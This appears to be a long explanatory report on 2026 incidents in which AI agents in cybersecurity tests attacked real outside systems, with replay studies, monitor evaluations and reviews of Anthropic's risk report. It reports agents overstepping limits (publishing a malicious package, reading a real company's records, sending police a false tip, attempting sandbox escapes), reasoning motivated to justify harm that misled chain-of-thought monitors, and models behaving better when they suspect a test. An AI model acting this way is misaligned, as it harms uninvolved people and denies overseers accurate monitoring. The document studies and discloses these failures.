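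AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding monitors that watch each test as it runs, and reassessing how it designs tests. It has also committed to running tests of this kind offline until it has stronger controls. It scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for cases it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

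### Replaying the attack

In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. The agent had called the people it was targeting "personas". If it sincerely thought they were simulated, better information might have stopped it. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies that tested this by replaying the incident without internet access.

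In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from edited summaries of its own work. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the agent offered the malicious code, replaced words that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The researchers let the agent continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another program generated simulated responses from websites and tools. In separate runs, they asked the agent directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

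After about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The ban was also in the agent's own summary, which an agent may give less weight than a direct instruction from a user.

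These results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 honestly misunderstood the situation. It could work out that the target was real when asked, but it didn't act on this during the task. A supervisor who asks an agent whether its plan would hurt anyone may therefore get a correct answer that doesn't predict what the agent will do. Because the questions and the attacks came from separate runs, the experiment doesn't show whether having to answer would have made an agent stop.

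Anthropic's study suggests that it is easier to keep the agent from starting an attack than to stop it once the attack is under way. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the agent's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively calls this "momentum".

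AISI's clarifications also came late, after the agent had chosen its target and prepared the code, so the two studies are consistent. But in its early replays Anthropic changed the agent's own reasoning, while AISI changed the facts in a summary, and an agent may take its own doubts more seriously than facts it is given. If timing is the explanation, a correction typed halfway through a run may have little effect, and an engineer who sees her agent going wrong would do better to stop the run and start a new one with clearer instructions.

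### Bad reasons in plain English

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 so often said that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of the model's answers, was that the project was a planted target because it contained a settings file for Claude. Many human developers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. In 12% of answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026.

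Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, it should sometimes have made mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong, but they would need information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

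This weakens chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the most useful tools overseers have. OpenAI's agents had written in their chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, whereas Mythos 5 wrote a justification for its attack. A monitor that accepts the justification will conclude that the agent is doing what its testers wanted. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. Among the models AISI tested, between 11% and 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so there was often no stated doubt for a monitor to detect.

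A monitor could still check the agent's reasons against the facts. Given a list of the systems in the test, it could flag any action against other systems, regardless of the agent's explanation. Filters on dangerous cyber work may also be harder to mislead with such explanations. Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5, the publicly available version of the model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

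### How other models behaved

In AISI's replays of the incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst case, and the six also included two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

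A single incident might also have unusual features, so the researchers built 100 fictional scenarios. Each gave an agent a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often agents tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason they gave in their chain of thought when they didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
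|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

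GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it found no workable way to attack, and it might have attacked with an easier opportunity or a little more skill. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be wrong or outside its task. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because that model reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

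The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose with each generation, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. AISI had found this increase before Astra's release and reported it in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may explain part of the increase, since a more capable model runs into fewer practical obstacles. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, or one run in 300.

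### Better training or awareness of being tested

Anthropic saw the same improvement in its own replays, where Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI doesn't reject that explanation, but says it can't separate the effect of better alignment from the effect of models suspecting a test. The newer models more often wrote in their chain of thought that someone might be testing their alignment, and models that suspected this generally didn't attack.

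Two kinds of suspicion can bias a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it would be in real use. A model that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave well for that reason and look safer than it is.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore exaggerate what it would do on the real internet, although its attacks were still outside the task it had been given. The second problem affects the newer Claude models, which raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of its runs, so suspicion can't have lowered its attack rate by much.

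Suppose one model attacks in 1% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test. Another never attacks when it suspects a test, but attacks in 20% of runs when it doesn't. If the second model suspects a test in 95% of test runs, it will also score 1%. In real use, it might suspect a test in only 5% of runs, which would raise its overall attack rate to 19%. The retailer's engineer, comparing the two test scores, would have no reason to prefer the first model.

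To tell such models apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too. In a small experiment on task cheating in November 2026, peralice added one line to the instructions, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

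peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. It covers one artificial environment, and cheating on a task is a much milder offence than attacking a stranger. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from suspecting one. But the experiment shows that a new model can behave much better when it knows someone is measuring its conduct, and that its predecessor may hardly do so at all. It also points to some real progress, since Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the extra line. Better training and greater awareness can both be at work in the same model.

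Developers could publish this kind of comparison themselves. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal computations to look for test awareness, including awareness the model never writes down. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, the tools linked such awareness to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about what the awareness did. The awareness could have made the model more honest, more cautious or more reckless, and readers need to know which, and by how much, to adjust the audit's results.

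Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing around it is real. Mythos 5 made the same claim about a maintainer who was a real person, and OpenAI has found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from its own staff.

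## Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cyber tests for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

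An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests in all three cases. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to escape from a sandbox. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards.

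Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three cases came from six runs, so a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six.

### Two searches

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records instead of applying one fixed check to every file. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the break-in was in that set. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently.

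Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

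People could not have done the second stage. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 770 working years, and ten minutes would often be too short. The runs behind the four break-ins each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The search could still have missed harmful actions. If an agent caused harm without leaving a recognisable sign of internet access in its transcript, the first stage would have discarded the run before Claude saw it. In the second stage, Claude was judging the work of other Claude models and could have accepted a bad explanation for a harmful action. The search also couldn't cover runs whose transcripts Anthropic didn't have.

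Finding the four known cases again is only modest evidence that the search works. If it missed a quarter of all such cases, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

### The four break-ins

All four tests came from Irregular. The instructions for each test wrongly stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

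| Model | Task | What it reached | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag | A public software library, 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and a security company's live database | No. The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Retrieve a flag from machines in the test network | One unrelated company's systems | Yes, after it recognised the name of a real company |
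| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application | A real company with almost the same name, including its user records | No. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access when the company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Retrieve a flag from a machine in the test network | An outside party's system and one person's private information | No. It reached its token budget |

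In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects, because the model had obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to get the package published, and at one point looked for money to pay for something it needed. Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

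PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware, so ordinary users were probably not harmed. One of those companies' scanners leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database. A malicious version of a popular component could do far more damage in an hour.

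Two of the models looked elsewhere only after their intended targets had become unreachable. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do that didn't work. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with an option to end a broken task without penalty. The model took that option every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to give up might therefore have prevented two of the four break-ins.

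### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. The main evidence was the models' chain of thought, which often described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning (which AISI calls motivated reasoning) and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

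Anthropic tested the models' stated beliefs partly by changing the evidence in a run and restarting it from a chosen point. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have made it more cautious. AISI later got a similar result when it replayed the attack from its own test.

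Only a blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet worked. When researchers added one, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model immediately in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since.

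Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers told it that the operators would not read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually backed off and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

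These answers are hard to interpret because they changed with the wording of the question. A simpler test gives clearer evidence that Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described about 1% of it that way. Something about being in the middle of the task evidently interfered with its judgement.

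Finally, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with experimental tools that translate parts of it into words. In its written reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of these actions, or 19%, one tool produced a description indicating that the surroundings were real. This is consistent with doubts that the model never wrote down, but the tool can also produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

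The experiments also showed that one hopeful result in the July findings may have been lucky. Anthropic had pointed out that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance at each step can add up over a long run.

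### Permission mattered more to Opus 4.7

The explanation for Opus 4.7 is different. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website from the test network and the name matched. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

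Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour. In replays, the model acted against the company 69% of the time without the added evidence and 67% of the time with it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only involved reading, without changing anything. A firm note in the model's instructions cut the rate to zero.

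A warning that works on one model may therefore have little effect on another. If the retailer's engineer tells her agent that it is connected to the live shop, an agent that assumes it has permission may carry on. She would do better to tell it not to touch the live shop, or to ask who authorised the change. Anthropic now wants outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the test. Such claims can be false, as they were in all four cases, and a model that discovers this has no instruction to follow.

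AI models graded most of the results in these experiments, and researchers couldn't check every grade by hand. The comparisons are more reliable than the individual percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient usually affects both sides of a comparison. Each experiment also started from a single incident, and other attacks by the same models might have gone differently.

### Which safeguards would have caught them

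Anthropic ran several safeguards on the transcripts of the first three cases. It reports that a live monitor built in August catches this kind of behaviour reliably. When an agent tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic designed it after learning about the break-ins, so these cases don't test how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

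The other safeguards gave more varied results:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous cyber work | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code's automated check | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the case, but only because the model had written about the harm |

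The filters would have ended each session almost at once, because they react to the instructions themselves, which describe an attack.

Claude Code's automated check did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because the attack looked like a normal exercise and the check had instructions to allow those. When the check blocked the other two models, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again.

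Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation misled the offline monitor, which is part of the monitoring described in Anthropic's August risk report. When researchers hid the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half of the actions. But hiding the chain of thought would not have worked for the internal research model, because its written reasoning was the only evidence of what it was doing. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate anything flagged in either run.

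Anthropic also uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, including ones that reward cheating. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use longer than necessary.

### Why tests before release gave no warning

Anthropic had tested each of its released models for alignment, but those tests didn't show that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. A developer could test a practically unlimited number of situations, and Anthropic hadn't thought to give a model a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and contained conflicting signs about whether it was real.

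Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

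To see how other models would behave, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, run by an AI auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5, the lowest rate.

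In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had attacked in at most 1% of runs. The figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions and its auditor was looking for harmful behavior. But a developer could describe the same model as almost safe or as dangerous in a third of runs, depending on the test. Mythos 5 did much worse than the two newer models in both tests, which is more informative than any single rate.

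Anthropic also tested whether models would try to break out of a sandbox during ordinary programming and data work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, tried in 70%. The problem therefore also occurs outside hacking exercises, in tasks closer to the work that the furniture retailer's agent does.

In every hacking run with severe harm, the model had described its situation as at least partly fake. The models were right in these runs, so the rates may exaggerate the danger to real systems. But Mythos 5 had been just as dismissive of evidence that its situation was real when it published a package that real systems installed.

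### Milder actions on real websites

A month after the September report, Anthropic disclosed less serious behaviour, some of it from staff's everyday use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data, or evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the break-ins.

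The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and less capable model than Mythos 5. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page with a form for public tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

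The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it on 7 October and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". No one at Anthropic knew about the tip for most of that time, but the company took nine days to tell the police after finding it.

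Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing was blocking the model. The case didn't involve a capability gap either. Almost anyone reading the transcript would have seen at once that a made-up witness statement was wrong, but nobody read it in time. A search for break-ins could also easily miss a form that any visitor to the site was allowed to submit.

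In the Ukrainian account *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) reports that the October cases emerged from the review that began in July, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic lacked real-time awareness of what its models were doing. He adds that Anthropic does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Customers' agents can still go online, so they depend on the safeguards built into released models and on whoever supervises them.

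## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

On 14 August 2026, two weeks after disclosing the first three break-ins, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report covers the models it had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The report deals separately with misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

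The misalignment section covers only the risk that a model will use its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model might do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage a particular project. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help a future model. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It might also undermine another AI developer or a major government. An agent that wrecked the furniture retailer's shop would not count, so the engineer can learn little about her own risk from the rating.

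### The eight claims

Anthropic distinguishes faults it knows about from faults it may have missed. A missed fault could be pervasive, affecting many kinds of work, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular circumstances. For example, an agent that works honestly on everything except password checks has a context-dependent fault. The last column of the table is an assessment of the argument, not Anthropic's own description.

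| Anthropic's claim | Why the conclusion needs it | How far it rests on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Otherwise a clean record might mean that a model hid its behaviour | Heavily, since it concerns whether models can defeat oversight |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | These faults certainly exist | Heavily, since staff must have seen the worst of them |
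| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Anthropic is less sure it could contain this kind | Partly, alongside tests and training experiments |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Tests can easily miss this kind | Partly, alongside the limits of what models can do |
| 5. Staff would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the faults in Claims 2 and 4 | Those claims leave some risk | Heavily, alongside sandboxes, code review and security |
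| 6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent it from pervasive misalignment | Claim 3 could be wrong | Partly |
| 7. The list of dangers is good enough | A missing danger would be missing from the total | Slightly |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A person or model could tamper with training | Partly, since the culprit would have to avoid detection |

For each type of fault, Anthropic in effect multiplies the probability that the fault exists, the probability that it would lead to catastrophic harm, and the probability that the company would fail to prevent that harm. Known faults are certain to exist, so the argument about them depends on Claims 2 and 5. The argument about pervasive faults depends mainly on Claim 3, because Claim 6 is only a modest fallback.

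Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. Earlier models with similar training showed no sign of severe pervasive misalignment. When staff deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. It would be surprising if such misalignment had arisen in ordinary training without any sign of it at the time. Anthropic's alignment tests also didn't find any. The last reason looks weaker now than it did in August, because those tests had missed how badly Mythos 5 might behave in a hacking exercise. That behaviour may not amount to severe pervasive misalignment, but it was a serious fault.

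Claim 2 has held up better. Anthropic argued that its models' known faults came from trying too hard to complete the task, and that it had no evidence of hidden aims. The motivated reasoning and recklessness behind the break-ins don't require a hidden aim, and on 31 August Anthropic pointed out that it had described both faults in earlier documents. But nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins for up to seven months, which counts against Claim 5.

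### How much depends on monitoring

Claim 5 relies on repetition when the harm is reversible and comes from Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them where monitors operate, and that the monitors would catch at least one and staff would then stop the rest. Repetition helps a lot if the attempts are independent. A monitor with a 30% chance of catching each attempt would catch at least one of ten 97% of the time. But if the same excuse gets past the monitor every time, it is hardly more likely to catch one of ten attempts than to catch a single attempt.

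Anthropic treats separately some dangers that don't fit this argument. If a model copies itself to outside computers, catching its second attempt is too late. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. If it does this slightly over months of research, there may be no single action to catch. Anthropic accepts that sandbagging is hard to detect, but thinks it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

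The argument also relies on monitoring both for much of the evidence that models have no dangerous hidden faults and to stop the harm if they do. An error about how well monitoring works therefore affects the risk estimate twice. Suppose, for illustration, that there is initially a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault that would lead it to attempt serious harm, and that monitoring would expose such a fault 90% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance of such a fault drops to about 1%. The same monitoring would miss 10% of harmful attempts, so the chance of an attempt that nobody stops is about 0.1%.

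If monitoring instead works only half the time, finding nothing still leaves a 5% chance of a fault. Half the attempts would get through, so the chance of an unstopped attempt is about 2.6%. Monitoring that is a little over half as good therefore makes the risk 24 times as high. The true effect could be smaller, because Anthropic has other evidence and safeguards, but some of those also depend on people noticing when something is wrong.

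### Doubts that Anthropic raises itself

Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems. It lists four limitations of its argument:

- Models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as developers scale them up.
- They may recognise tests more often than it thinks.
- Context-dependent faults may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

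The first would undermine Claim 1, and with it much of the evidence for Claims 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic also wrote that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had made it less confident that serious misalignment would be easy to notice. It added that it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test of Mythos 5. Anthropic included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could find errors in the reasoning but is a poor check on whether Claude models can be trusted.

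Anthropic also disclosed embarrassing facts. The Next Web reports that the company didn't run its filters against biological weapons on contractors' chats until April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi highlights that training had put pressure on models' chain of thought. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that only looks good.

Anthropic has at least raised its risk ratings as its models improved, as one would expect. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. A company that only wanted to reassure people could have kept the same rating and left out the warning. The eight claims also make the argument easier to criticise, since a reader can see which conclusions would fail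 if one of them were wrong.

### Why METR agreed

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

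A reader can accept the rating and reject much of the argument for it without contradiction. The retailer's engineer could be sure that an old model won't break into her payment system, because it lacks the ability, and still not know whether her monitor would notice a more capable model doing so. Anthropic also relies on limited capabilities, most directly in Claims 1 and 4. The disagreement is about how much confidence the rest of the argument adds.

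That matters because capabilities grow. In the example with weak monitoring, there was a 2.6% chance of an attempt that nobody stopped. If the model has so little skill that only one such attempt in a hundred would succeed, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.03%. If it has enough skill to succeed half the time, the chance is 1.3%, even with the same alignment and monitoring. A more capable model may also be better at avoiding the monitors, which would raise the figure further.

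The review was already somewhat out of date when it appeared. At METR's estimated pace, time horizons would have grown by about 85% between 15 July and 20 October, and Anthropic had released newer models. A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily make a model better at sabotage or concealment, and some of the newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in tests. Still, anyone who wants to extend METR's agreement to a later model has to check what that model can do.

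Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low risk rating is weak evidence of safety if the methods would give a dangerous model the same rating. The problem would be worst for the most capable models, because limited ability would no longer prevent them from doing serious harm if a test missed their faults.

METR judged the monitoring less favourably than the public evidence would suggest, because its reviewers had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. These examples made the monitoring look weaker, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold such examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone avoid it, but readers of the public report will then tend to overestimate Anthropic's safeguards.

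Anthropic commented on the review before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response, mostly to wording, but kept all their conclusions. By then Anthropic had taken its internal evaluations offline, so it evidently had some doubts of its own about the monitoring.

### What METR could see and publish

METR described its October review as "relatively lightweight." It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so it could judge whether the evidence in the report supported the conclusions, but it couldn't examine the monitors themselves or look for evidence that Anthropic had omitted. A fuller investigation might have found the safeguards better or worse than they appeared.

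METR had seen more evidence in some earlier reviews. When Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, METR asked follow-up questions and received further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. When it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could also use its own measurements of the model. Such outside evidence is harder to get for Model 2, which no customer has used.

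In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields.

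Anthropic announced much wider access for METR on 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis. METR had agreed to do the October review before these terms existed, so the reviewers worked under the old ones.

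METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. It covers the same August report but a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. The conditions were also different:

| | October review, on misalignment | November review, on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | The internal risk report alone | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
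| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact non-public information |
| What it removed | Nothing | Some material, with a description of each redaction important to the conclusions |
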